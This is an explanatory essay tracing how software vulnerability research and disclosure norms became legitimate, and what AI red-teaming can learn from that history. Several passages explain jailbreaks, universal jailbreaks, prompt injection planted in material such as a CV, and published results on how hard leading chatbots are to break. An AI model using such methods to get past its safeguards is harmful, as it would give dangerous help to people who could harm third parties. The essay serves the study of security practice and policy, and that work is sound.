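# How offensive security research became legitimate, and what AI red-teaming can learn from it

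## What vulnerability research and AI red-teaming are

Vulnerability research is the search for weaknesses in software and hardware that would let someone break their security. AI red-teaming tests an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. People in both fields attack things that others made and rely on, usually so that somebody will fix them. In the early 1990s, companies and police often treated people who looked for flaws in other people's software as criminals or nuisances. Thirty years later, many such researchers make a living at it, follow published rules and have some legal protection. AI red-teaming is much younger and took off around 2022, as chatbots that run on large language models (systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) came into wide use. It borrowed its name and part of its vocabulary from computer security.

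### From discovery to patch

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A vulnerability can come from a programming mistake, a careless setting, or two sound components that interact badly.

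When a visitor types a name and password into a login page, for example, the site's program puts them into a query and sends it to a database. If the program pastes the text in carelessly, the database may read part of it as a command, and a visitor who knows this can get in without a password. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after the language of the queries. David C explains how to fix it properly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The programmer writes the query in a form that keeps commands and visitors' text apart, so the database cannot confuse them, whatever anyone types.

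Suppose the flaw is in a software package that many sites use. The person who finds it reports it to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software and can fix it. Some reports only warn that something is wrong, but a report is more useful if it includes an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability, because the vendor's engineers can run it and see the problem. Researchers call an exploit that only demonstrates the flaw a proof of concept. The vendor's staff triage the report by checking it, ranking it against other reports and sending it to whoever can act on it.

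In the ideal case that CERT/CC describes, the vendor acknowledges the report quickly and tells the reporter when to expect a patch, which the reporter may test before release. The two exchange drafts of their advisories, the public notices that describe the flaw and the remedy, and publish them on an agreed day together with the patch. An entry follows in the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. Many cases go differently. A vendor may stop answering or dispute that the flaw is serious, or several vendors may have the same flaw and only some of them reply. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can then act as go-between. Even in a smooth case, the people who run the software still have to install the patch, and they often do so late.

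Throughout this process, the knowledge that helps a defender would help an attacker just as much. A thief could reproduce the flaw by following the same steps as the vendor's engineer. An advisory that tells a shop to update its software also tells everyone else that shops that have not updated are vulnerable. But keeping a flaw secret also puts users at risk, because they cannot protect themselves against a danger they have not heard of, and someone else can find the same flaw independently. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) describes harm reduction as a balance in which defenders should become able to act without attackers gaining an advantage.

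People strike that balance differently. Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability's details to everyone, with or without the vendor's consent. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor first and publishing later, usually once there is a fix or a disclosure deadline has passed, even if there is still no fix. Its older name was responsible disclosure, which CERT/CC and many other organisations dropped because people disagreed about whether the irresponsible party was the finder who published without a patch or the vendor who took too long to write one.

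### What AI red-teamers do

The term "red team" comes from military war-gaming, where a group of officers played the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the term passed from there into computer security and then into AI. In computer security, an organisation normally hires a red team to simulate an attack on its own systems, and the two sides agree on rules of engagement first. A vulnerability researcher, by contrast, may well pick a product that nobody asked her to examine. In AI, "red-teaming" covers both hired teams and uninvited outsiders, which causes some confusion about what permission a "red-teamer" has.

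AI red-teaming also covers much else. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines red-teaming as a "structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen undesirable behaviour. Some of this testing is done by one person improvising prompts, and some by a script that sends thousands of stored prompts to a model and counts the failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that such automated work is hard to tell apart from ordinary safety benchmarking.

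Before testing starts, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of test prompts, and found that their professional backgrounds shaped whether they treated the job as open exploration or as classification. The collections also define harm differently. In HH-RLHF, a set of about 38,000 comparisons from the AI developer Anthropic, harm is what human raters judged harmful. In AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, it is whatever violates the model's own safety constraints. HarmBench uses a standard list of categories, such as violence and self-harm. Testing the login page doesn't raise this problem, because everyone agrees that a stranger should not get into a customer's account.

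Some failures take specialists to find or judge. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has subject-matter experts stress-test AI systems for the most serious risks, and also uses automated question sets and simulated computer networks. The institute is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems developed by others.

Much of this testing targets safeguards, which are meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, and may also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak is the most valuable kind to an attacker because it works across most forbidden requests, so the attacker doesn't need to find a new input for each one.

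The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding them was taking more work. For certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. By mid-2026, developers differed widely in how well their models resisted attack. The research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable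 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. These results show that not every leading chatbot can be broken in an afternoon, though a model that withstands one test on one budget may still fall to someone with more time.

### How a jailbreak differs from a hole in the software

A public chatbot consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software, such as accounts, databases and payment pages. That software has ordinary vulnerabilities. If a mistake in it lets one customer read another's conversations, a security engineer will recognise the problem at once, and fixing it will probably mean changing a few lines of code.

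In a jailbreak, the user typically gets text that the developer did not want him to have through the service's ordinary interface, without breaking into an account or seeing private data. The person at risk is often a third party whom the user might go on to harm, rather than the user or the developer. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that small code changes often fix conventional vulnerabilities, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may only make the jailbreak rarer or harder to carry out without removing the underlying weakness. People disagree about whether this makes a jailbreak a different kind of thing from a software vulnerability or only an awkward example of one.

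Prompt injection lies somewhere between the two. The attacker is usually an outsider who plants instructions in material that the AI system will read, and the victim is the person using the system. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV for a recruiter's software to follow. In a jailbreak, as Vassilev and colleagues use the term, the attacker is the system's own user.

Some failures involve no attacker, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asked an innocent question. The broader term "AI flaw" means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or similar policy, with or without an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, worded much like CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, but extends "security policy" to include safety and other undesirable effects. This extension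 also brings in every disagreement about what a chatbot ought to say.

### Two finders

Suppose two researchers each find a flaw in a product made by a company they don't work for. One discovers that an online shop's login page will let her into an account without the password. The other discovers that a public chatbot will answer a request its developer has forbidden, such as one for help making a dangerous chemical. Both want the problem fixed and some credit for finding it.

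The login page runs on the shop's computers, so the researcher needs to know whether she is allowed to test it. In many countries it is a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation, and good intentions may not be a defence. The shop can remove much of this risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith research from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. (A legal rule can give the same protection and binds more people.) Good-faith research is testing meant to improve security or safety and done in a way that avoids harm. Avoiding harm is fairly easy on a login page, because she can open two accounts of her own and get from one into the other without seeing any customer's data. The chatbot researcher has only typed into a chat box and has not broken into anything, but he may have violated the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close his account.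 Keeping his test harmless is also harder, because the proof of the flaw is the forbidden answer itself, and he may need a chemist to tell him whether it is dangerous or wrong but confidently stated.

She tells the shop, which runs the site and can change it. He would clearly tell the developer first, but Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced AI researchers did not know which to use. The same input may also work on other companies' models, in which case he has to report it to each of them. CERT/CC ran into an extreme version of this problem when it published a notice that anyone could fool image classifiers and similar systems with slightly altered inputs. The weakness affected every classifier trained with gradient descent, the standard method. CERT/CC had no vendor to notify, because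 the inventors of the method had not deployed the systems at risk and nobody had a list of those who had.

The shop can repair its page in place, and no one else needs to install anything. Flaws of this kind often never become public, although the researcher may want to write hers up after the repair. The chatbot researcher has no equally clear point at which to publish. The developer may block the exact input he sent while close variants still work, so a detailed account could still help an attacker months later. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines for such cases, and suggest treating the underlying weakness as a class and each attack as a separate vulnerability within it. In practice, disclosure is often less orderly, and many jailbreaks simply appear on social media.

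The shop may run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Each bounty has a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw that qualify. Most would cover a way past the login page, but a forbidden answer from a chatbot may not qualify. Longpre and colleagues report that Google distinguishes four categories of prompt attack in its bounty for AI products and accepts three, and that it sends content violations to other channels. Some developers have opened separate bounties for jailbreaks. Otherwise, the chatbot researcher's best chance of being paid is to join a developer's own red team or a third-party evaluator.

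### Four parts of legitimacy

The login researcher is better placed than the chatbot researcher in nearly every respect, and her advantages fall into four categories. Legal permission means that she can find out beforehand what she may test, and that the law or the owner will protect her if she keeps to it. With agreed rules of disclosure, she knows whom to approach and how long to wait, and the vendor knows what to expect from her. Paid demand means that somebody will openly buy her skill or her findings. Professional standing is harder to define, but it shows in whether employers and officials regard the work as a skilled occupation, and in how a company reacts when a stranger reports that its product is broken. Researchers in a field without standing do not get the presumption of benevolence that CERT/CC advises companies to make, which rests on the idea that someone who takes the trouble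 to report a flaw probably wants it fixed.

A field can have some of these without the others. The best members of the 1980s hacker underground had great standing among their peers but no legal permission. A broker who buys exploits and keeps them secret provides a paying market but discloses nothing to the vendor. AI red-teaming has acquired the parts in an unusual order. Developers hire red-teamers and the European Union's AI Act refers to their methods, yet in 2025 Sinha and colleagues still listed formal procedures and responsible disclosure among the things the field lacked.

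## How hackers won a hearing and then jobs, 1988–2002

Hackers gained professional standing and paid work in software security in the 1990s, well before they had dependable legal protection. They did so largely by publishing information that officials and companies had shared only within a small group.

### A closed circle

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that hit about 6,000 computers on the early Internet. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) recounts how William Scherlis, who had helped to deal with the worm, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" to the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. On 14 November officials from DARPA and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh,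 and on 6 December DARPA announced it as the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT.

DARPA (1988) wanted CERT to build a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, officials, companies and, where appropriate, investigators. It also made CERT a focal point for identifying and repairing vulnerabilities on research networks. The plan gave no obvious role to hobbyists who found flaws at home.

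Private mailing lists had similar limits. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes Zardoz, an exclusive list on which cautious subscribers only hinted at new bugs, while others complained that the hints were useless. The moderator of a restricted list for Unix, the operating system that ran much of the Internet, explained his compromise in a 1989 notice, *Security mailing list*. He didn't believe in security through secrecy, but he also wouldn't spread "cracking" methods to the world as soon as they became known.

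*Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes the people who handled security incidents in these years as a tight-knit community that relied on personal trust. That worked while the network was small. By the mid-1990s, they could not keep up with the attacks or easily trust the newcomers who offered to help. They also looked for different qualities than the ones hackers admired. A late-1990s handbook advised new response teams that a recruit's willingness to follow procedures mattered far more than technical experience.

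To people outside the circle, CERT's advisories were often too vague to use. Carl Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, complained that an advisory might say only that a program called rdist had a problem and that no users should have access to it. He couldn't tell whether the bug lay in old code that many vendors had copied or in one vendor's changes, so anyone with an unlisted version couldn't know whether it was at risk. Chris Wysopal, a member of the Boston hacker group the L0pht (pronounced "loft"), recalled in the BlueHat Podcast's *BlueHat 2024 Day 1 Keynote* (2024) that a report sent to CERT in the early 1990s disappeared. The vendor might do nothing, or might fix the flaw without telling customers, who then didn't know they had anything to install.

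Wysopal campaigned against this system for years and is not a neutral witness, but Corey was writing at the time about notices that anyone could read. CERT also had defenders, including the Purdue computer scientist Gene Spafford. When a subscriber sneered that CERT might get round to an advisory in a year or so, Spafford (1994) replied that CERT's job was to respond to incidents, not to research or report bugs, and that people should ask how long the vendor would take. His reply was fair to CERT's staff, although DARPA had originally given them a broader role.

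### Bugtraq

Scott Chasin opened a mailing list called Bugtraq on 5 November 1993 for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix, including how to exploit them. His welcome message said that the list was for recognising and preventing holes, not for breaking into systems. Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* explains that Chasin left the list unmoderated at first so that nobody had to wait for an intermediary to approve a report, remove the awkward parts and turn the rest into a vague advisory.

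In the first message in the archive, a hacker called Peter Shipley explained how to exploit the flaw described in a recent CERT advisory, and he posted it under the advisory's title. Brian Bartholomew (1993) of the University of Florida's mathematics department replied first. He thanked Shipley for leaving out the "legal noise" and hoped that people would write such posts so that readers could put them straight into an automated testing system.

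The practical case for full disclosure was that an administrator with the details could test her own machines and improvise a defence before the vendor produced a patch. She might need to, because attackers often knew about the flaw already. Corey gave the example of sendmail, a widely used mail program. One hole in it had been known for a long time, but a fix came quickly only after someone posted instructions for using it. Publication also gave outsiders some leverage over companies. Simson Garfinkel recalled in CSO (2005) that the people finding flaws in the 1990s were increasingly students, independent consultants and "reformed hackers", and that many who wrote to a company about a flaw never heard back. A company could ignore an email more easily than a working exploit that all its customers could see. Opponents thought this was close to extortion, and pointed out that the exploit reached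 attackers on the same day as customers.

Bugtraq, the best-known outlet for full disclosure, began unmoderated but had a moderator for most of its life, who filtered out junk and booby-trapped code rather than dangerous knowledge. In February 1995 Chasin, in *Message from the moderator*, threatened to expel people who posted irrelevant messages, along with everyone else at their Internet domain. By 19 May the list had 2,500 subscribers, and Chasin had removed 43 of them in two days. He still welcomed exploit programs, along with patches, workarounds and accounts of dealing with vendors. On 5 June he made Bugtraq a moderated list because of "the ridiculous amount of noise". Goerzen and Coleman found that moderation later also held back stolen credit card numbers and the occasional exploit that hid a Trojan horse, a program that secretly attacks whoever runs it.

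Messages from NASA and from MITRE, a research contractor to the US government, appeared on the list next to messages from domains like dis.org. Readers could judge a post without knowing its author, because they could test what it described. The incident responders, by contrast, relied on personal acquaintance to decide whom to trust. Trust based on testing favoured people with skill and no credentials, and it also led to cooperation. In January 1995 CERT thanked five people for their work on a mail program, among them the hackers Karl Strickland and Neil Woods and the academic Wietse Venema. When another subscriber complained that CERT should have just pointed to the hackers' own advisories, Strickland (1995) defended CERT. He wrote that its staff had given him and Woods early versions of the program, and that Woods had analysed these in detail and supplied code to fix the remaining problems.

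Vendors' engineers joined in. Wysopal remembers seeing Paul Leach, an architect of Microsoft's Windows NT, on Bugtraq. Some hackers began signing posts with their own names because they wanted careers in security and credit for their work.

### The campaign against Microsoft

Hackers in the 1990s also argued that the best way to test a system was to attack it. Dan Farmer, then at Sun, and Wietse Venema had set out this approach in the paper "Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It." They later automated their attacks in a free tool called SATAN, and Farmer's next employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him for releasing it. Wysopal points out that the company ISS was soon selling software that did much the same job.

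Microsoft became the main target. It was marketing Windows NT as a more secure alternative to Unix, and by 1997 Bugtraq carried so many reports of flaws in NT that the consultant Russ Cooper started a separate list for them. Vendors often dismissed such reports as "theoretical", according to Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security*. The L0pht adopted the slogan "making the theoretical practical".

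In March 1997 a free-software developer, Jeremy Allison, released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access to a Windows NT machine copy its users' hashed passwords into a file. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that nobody can directly unscramble, but a program can scramble many guesses the same way and look for a match. Microsoft replied that the problem was "not a security flaw" and only showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts.

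The L0pht responded with L0phtCrack, a program that guessed the passwords. Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, told Dennis Fisher in *'Microsoft Was Freaking Out'* (2018) that he wrote it in about a day while ill with flu, because his employer was bringing in Windows machines and he couldn't check whether their passwords were strong. Wysopal gave it a graphical interface, and the group sold it for around $20. L0phtCrack worked well because NT stored passwords in a weak form. A later version also undercut Microsoft's defence, because it could capture login exchanges as they crossed a network, which didn't require an administrator's account. Administrators bought L0phtCrack to find users with bad passwords, but thieves could use it just as easily.

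That July, at the first Black Hat, a Las Vegas conference for security professionals, a hacker called Hobbit described weaknesses in the protocol Windows used for sharing files. Leach was in the audience and twice interrupted to object. A few days later he and Microsoft's NT marketing director had dinner with Hobbit, Zatko and Yobie Benjamin, a hacker and consultant who had brokered the meeting. Wysopal says Leach wanted to know why people who didn't work for Microsoft were doing this at all. The marketing director told the trade paper *EE Times* that the hackers "do a service". Benjamin called the dinner a good first effort. Zatko thought someone had forced the Microsoft men to come, and said he had nearly walked out after about seven minutes. Within weeks the L0pht had posted a new version of L0phtCrack with a long, insulting essay on NT.

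On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified before a US Senate subcommittee under their hacker names. They said they could take down the Internet in 30 minutes, and the senators praised them warmly, as Michael Fitzgerald (2007) recounts in *LOpht in Transition*. Government auditors and an established computer scientist, Peter Neumann, testified at the same hearing. Wysopal, a L0pht member, says the group was invited because it had "made trouble", which got it into the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* and made the Senate's staff want to hear from it.

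The same year another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let one person control another's Windows computer remotely, with or without the owner's consent. Microsoft blamed the hackers. The group replied that Microsoft was selling software full of holes and wanted its customers to blame someone else. The first version was downloaded more than 500,000 times, according to *Hackers open door to Windows*, Niall McKay's *Financial Times* report on the launch of the second. Security and anti-virus companies flocked to that launch to get a copy.

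Even so, Microsoft was changing how it dealt with people who found flaws in its software. In 1998, Wysopal recalls, the head of its new security response team asked the L0pht to send reports before publishing them, and promised to fix the flaws and say when the fixes were ready. That September, Microsoft credited someone outside the company in a security bulletin for finding a flaw, which Wysopal thinks was a first. Microsoft gave up nothing by giving public credit, and the credit helped researchers persuade their employers that publishing was good for business. From the end of the decade on, both sides turned such agreements into formal disclosure rules.

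The L0pht's members wanted to live off their research, but the group couldn't pay them full-time. In January 2000 it merged with @stake, a new consulting firm with $10 million in venture capital. Most security consultants at the time either worked through compliance checklists for accounting firms or configured products they had sold. @stake offered to look at a client's network or product as an attacker would, for a couple of hundred dollars an hour.

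Microsoft itself became a client after two worms attacked its software in 2001. Code Red infected about 359,000 Microsoft servers in under 14 hours, and Nimda followed. In January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff in the "Trustworthy Computing" memo that security was now the company's highest priority. Microsoft halted programming and had its developers read a book on secure code, but soon found that it needed people who knew how to build security into the work. It first brought in consultants from a firm called Foundstone but, according to Wysopal, dropped them because they wouldn't stop wearing Foundstone polo shirts. @stake then helped secure IIS 6, a complete rewrite of Microsoft's web server. Its consultants diagrammed how data moved through the program to find the points an attacker could reach. They also bombarded it with malformed input to see what broke, a method known as fuzzing, and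 showed developers how an attacker would exploit a memory error. Microsoft later hired two of the team, Window Snyder and Frank Swiderski. Snyder went on to host BlueHat, a conference which from 2005 brought hackers to Microsoft to speak to its engineers.

### Disclosure, image and money

*Wearing Many Hats*, the full version of Goerzen and Coleman's study, gives two reasons for this turnaround. Hackers made full disclosure a recognised way of doing research, which gave them a public record of useful work. They also remade their image through stunts, cooperation with journalists and a new vocabulary of hats. White hats worked openly with vendors and within the law, while black hats wrote exploits to break into systems. Wysopal says the L0pht coined "gray hat" for itself because its members were neither consultants nor criminals and their tools could be used for both attack and defence. With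 these labels, companies could hire some hackers while still condemning others.

The study draws on dozens of interviews and on archives such as Bugtraq's. The archives are strong evidence of what people wrote at the time, but the interviews are weaker evidence, because people who made successful careers have reason to remember their youth as public service. Even members of the L0pht disagree about basic facts. One told Fisher that the group always worked with the vendor and coordinated the release, whereas Wysopal says that it practised full disclosure until 2000 and that Microsoft learned of flaws from Bugtraq like everyone else. The sample also favours famous hackers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* (2021), which announces a talk by Coleman, refers to "a select group of hackers", and what worked for a group with a good name and a gift for publicity may not have worked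 for others. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Wearing Many Hats*, Adam Shostack, who was there for much of the period, judges the history accurate but thinks it overlooks the cypherpunks, activists who were already worrying about government surveillance in the mid-1990s.

Demand for security work was growing regardless of what hackers did, which makes it harder to credit their own efforts for their acceptance. During the dotcom boom, investors put money into almost anything connected with the Internet, and the Clinton administration was hearing warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wanted security expertise of every kind, and several hackers went to work for it or advised it. Goerzen and Coleman acknowledge this but argue that hackers could take advantage of the demand only because they had already made themselves credible. Without that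 work, they say, it is "not clear" that anyone would have treated hackers as experts.

The order of events partly supports them. The Senate hearing and the @stake merger both came before the September 2001 attacks, so the attacks can't explain either. The boom can explain why investors had $10 million to spend, but not why they wanted to spend it on the L0pht when, as Fitzgerald notes, hackers still had an unsavoury reputation. The Gates memo, however, came four and a half years after the Las Vegas dinner and only months after Code Red and Nimda, and Wysopal himself says that the worms forced a drastic change. The campaign probably influenced whom Microsoft called for help more than when it called. Incident response had meanwhile become an occupation without much help from hackers, so the 2000s would have had a security workforce even without the campaign, though it might have included far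 fewer people skilled in attack.

### Novices with weapons

Marcus Ranum, a firewall pioneer and the technical head of a company that made intrusion-detection software, thought the campaign had done more harm than good. He attacked full disclosure in the opening speech at Black Hat in 2000 and at length in *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), his column for the magazine *;login:*. His main concern was ordinary users. They didn't read Bugtraq, and a published tool could reach "script kiddies", novices who ran other people's attacks without understanding them, hours before anyone had a defence.

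Ranum rejected the usual justifications for publishing exploits. He argued that publication had not taught programmers to avoid mistakes, since most of the exploits in use relied on kinds of error that had been familiar since the Morris worm. Nor did he think it forced vendors to act, because conscientious vendors patched anyway and the rest didn't care. Microsoft had still not repaired the password scheme that L0phtCrack defeated. Exploits had not frightened users into installing patches either, as a survey by Farmer had found that over 60% of Internet sites were running web servers with documented holes. Ranum also argued that administrators didn't need exploits to test their machines, since a tool could report that a program was out of date.

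Ranum also distrusted the motives of former black hats, writing in an earlier column that they had "gone legit" because they could make a great deal of money doing much what they had done before. He proposed a code of ethics that would forbid security professionals to distribute attack tools or teach people to break into systems. By December, he reported, about 70% of the messages he had received were supportive. Yet he had himself hired the L0pht to review his company's code, and he counted its members as friends.

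Defenders of full disclosure answered Ranum. Wysopal argued that without it, more dangerous attackers, who could find or buy flaws, would replace the script kiddies. Stuart McClure and Joel Scambray (2000), in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, said that break-ins had risen because the Internet had grown, and that a manager who ignored warnings would pay for security after seeing his own cracked password. Jay Heiser (2001), in *Full Disclosure?*, noted that McClure and Scambray sold a popular book of exploits and had offered no evidence for their larger claims. He shared many of Ranum's complaints but thought that neither side had done the economic research that could settle the question. He guessed that full disclosure and total secrecy were both very costly.

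Nobody in the dispute had good figures, but later events supported part of Ranum's case. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated an exploit for Microsoft's database software at Black Hat, with sample code. The Slammer worm then infected some 75,000 victims within minutes. Litchfield realised that its author might have used his code as a template, and he came to doubt the benefit of publishing such samples. The L0pht had already stopped including exploit code in its advisories because its members decided that it made attacks too easy, though they still published the flaws themselves. But the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told Fitzgerald in 2007 that without tools like L0phtCrack, Microsoft would still be insulting and suing researchers. Ranum and Schneier may both be right, because the same publications put pressure on Microsoft and harmed users.

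Some hackers opposed disclosure for nearly the opposite reason. The "anti-security" movement of the early 2000s held that exploits should stay with the skilled underground, and that security firms published them to scare customers into buying products. Some members encouraged their peers to hack white hats, with such success that professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage. One contributor to *true hacker apostasy* (2002), a thread on the new Full Disclosure mailing list, wrote that most of the "ethical hackers" at companies were not hackers at all. Timothy Miller (2002) partly sympathized with the anger, because parts of the industry did sell customers a false sense of security.

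People had called the L0pht's members sell-outs when they joined @stake, and Wysopal concedes that the charge had some truth, because paying clients have expectations. Goerzen and Coleman argue that many hackers were no longer ready to pick fights once they worked for the industry. @stake provided an example in 2003, when its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, co-wrote *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a report about the monopoly of Microsoft, an @stake client. Robin Miller's *Strong reactions to CCIA security report give it added credibility* describes how @stake fired Geer and took his name off its website.

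## How rules for disclosing flaws were settled

In 2000, anyone who found a flaw in a product could publish it at any time, and vendors had no agreed period to fix it first. Over the next two decades, hackers, coordinators and companies worked out a bargain in which the finder keeps quiet for a limited time while the vendor prepares a patch. They never agreed on the number of days, and most of the rules were one party's published promises about its own conduct.

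A few people had made such promises already. According to Duo, a hacker group called the Nomad Mobile Research Center decided in 1999 to give vendors a month's notice before publishing very serious flaws and a week to respond to other flaws. Russ Cooper, who ran the mailing list for Windows NT flaws, acted as a go-between. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) describes how he reproduced each flaw, then gave the vendor 48 hours to confirm it and 14 days to fix it. The finder could still insist on publishing at any time.

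### Five days to answer

The best-known early policy came from a hacker who called himself rain forest puppy. Vendors had been complaining that people who found flaws never gave them a chance, or that an "unwritten" standard required a certain number of days' notice. In June 2000 he wrote a standard down and announced it on Bugtraq in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000). He would follow it himself but didn't want to push it on anyone. That October, after more than 400 suggestions from readers, he issued a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000).

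Under version 2, the finder emails the vendor, which has five working days by the finder's calendar to reply. An automatic reply doesn't count. The finder should publish the flaw if the vendor doesn't reply. A vendor that replies must then send a progress report at least every five working days, and the finder may publish if the reports stop. The finder should help the vendor reproduce the flaw, and should consider waiting longer if the vendor gives a good reason.

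The policy set no deadline for a fix. It penalised vendors for failing to communicate, and a vendor that kept talking could expect as much time as it reasonably needed. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that, strictly speaking, they weren't entitled to any time at all. The finder also decided what to publish. Rain forest puppy favoured releasing everything, because he thought other researchers would soon work out a flaw from a vague warning and might not follow his rules.

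In return he asked for credit and supplied a sentence for vendors to use. He thought a free software licence might be a nice gesture, but he strongly discouraged payment or anything else that people could mistake for extortion.

### CERT's 45 days

On 3 October 2000 Shawn Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability team, announced a new policy to Bugtraq's readers in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From 9 October, the centre would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor had no patch. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if fixing it meant changing an established standard.

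This was a large change for an organisation that hackers had mocked for its vague, late notices. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, quoted Hernan as seeing a trend towards a middle ground between immediate disclosure and silence. The same week, the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski published a flaw in Internet Explorer after giving Microsoft 24 hours' notice.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which still had the 45-day rule in 2026, sets out what each party can expect. CERT/CC passes a report to the vendor as soon as it practically can, warns the vendor before publishing, and publishes the vendor's side if they disagree. It credits the finder, who can ask it to withhold her name from the vendor. Before publication, it may tell other people who can help, including operators of critical infrastructure. These duties all fall on CERT/CC, so the finder can still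 publish on her own and the vendor can still refuse to write a patch.

The centre continued to withhold exploits, arguing that they would harm far more people than they would help. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, objected to the delay, telling Government Technology that the "bad guys don't need 45 days". CERT/CC answers that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It also defends publishing flaws that have no patch because, in its experience, researchers who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have to publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act.

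### "Information anarchy"

Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, the team that received reports from outsiders. In 2001, a year after CERT/CC's announcement, he published an essay. *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* attacked people who released step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Five worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had just done billions of dollars' worth of damage. Each used flaws for which such instructions were public, and some reused the published file names and code.

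Like Marcus Ranum, Culp denied that exploits helped administrators or scared people into patching. He pointed out that vendors had released some of the relevant patches as much as a year before the worms appeared, yet few people had installed them. He wanted people who found flaws to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish only which products were at risk, what an attacker could do and how to stay safe.

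He didn't suggest a deadline for the vendor to finish, or say what finders should do if it never started. He suggested that customers ask security consultants about their disclosure policy before hiring them, which must have worried firms that depended on such contracts. He also warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers.

An editorial in the trade paper eWeek, *Killing the Messenger*, accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, made the more practical objection that an administrator can use an exploit to check that a patch has worked. Culp's evidence does show that published exploits helped the people who wrote the worms. But withholding them may not have stopped a competent attacker, who could work out what the vendor changed by comparing a program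 before and after a patch.

### The standard that nobody adopted

The next proposal came from Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal, the former L0pht member then at @stake. It grew out of a conference Microsoft held in November 2001, according to *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002). In February 2002 Christey and Wysopal submitted *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002) to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the Internet.

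Their draft distinguished what people "must" do from what they "should" do. A vendor must acknowledge a report within seven days and should send an update every seven days after that. It should try to resolve the flaw within 30 days and, if it cannot, must give specific reasons. If other vendors use the same code, it must tell them or a coordinator. It must also credit a finder who followed the process.

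The finder's duties were all of the weaker kind. She should give the vendor every detail she has, allow more time if the vendor is acting in good faith, and call in a coordinator if the vendor stops responding. If the time runs out, she should work with the coordinator to announce the flaw. Once a patch is out, the vendor may ask her to wait up to 30 days before publishing details that would help attackers, so that customers can install the patch. After that she decides how much to publish. Christey and Wysopal also warned vendors and customers not to assume that missing details would prevent an exploit.

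The IETF's security managers decided that rules of conduct didn't belong among technical standards, and the authors withdrew the draft in March. Critics had told them that their definition of responsible disclosure was too narrow and that the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. That December, a member of the IETF's mailing list blamed the failure on lack of interest. Christey still defended the 30 days on Bugtraq in August 2002, but he conceded that nobody had good statistics on how long vendors needed, which made the figure an educated guess, like CERT/CC's 45 days.

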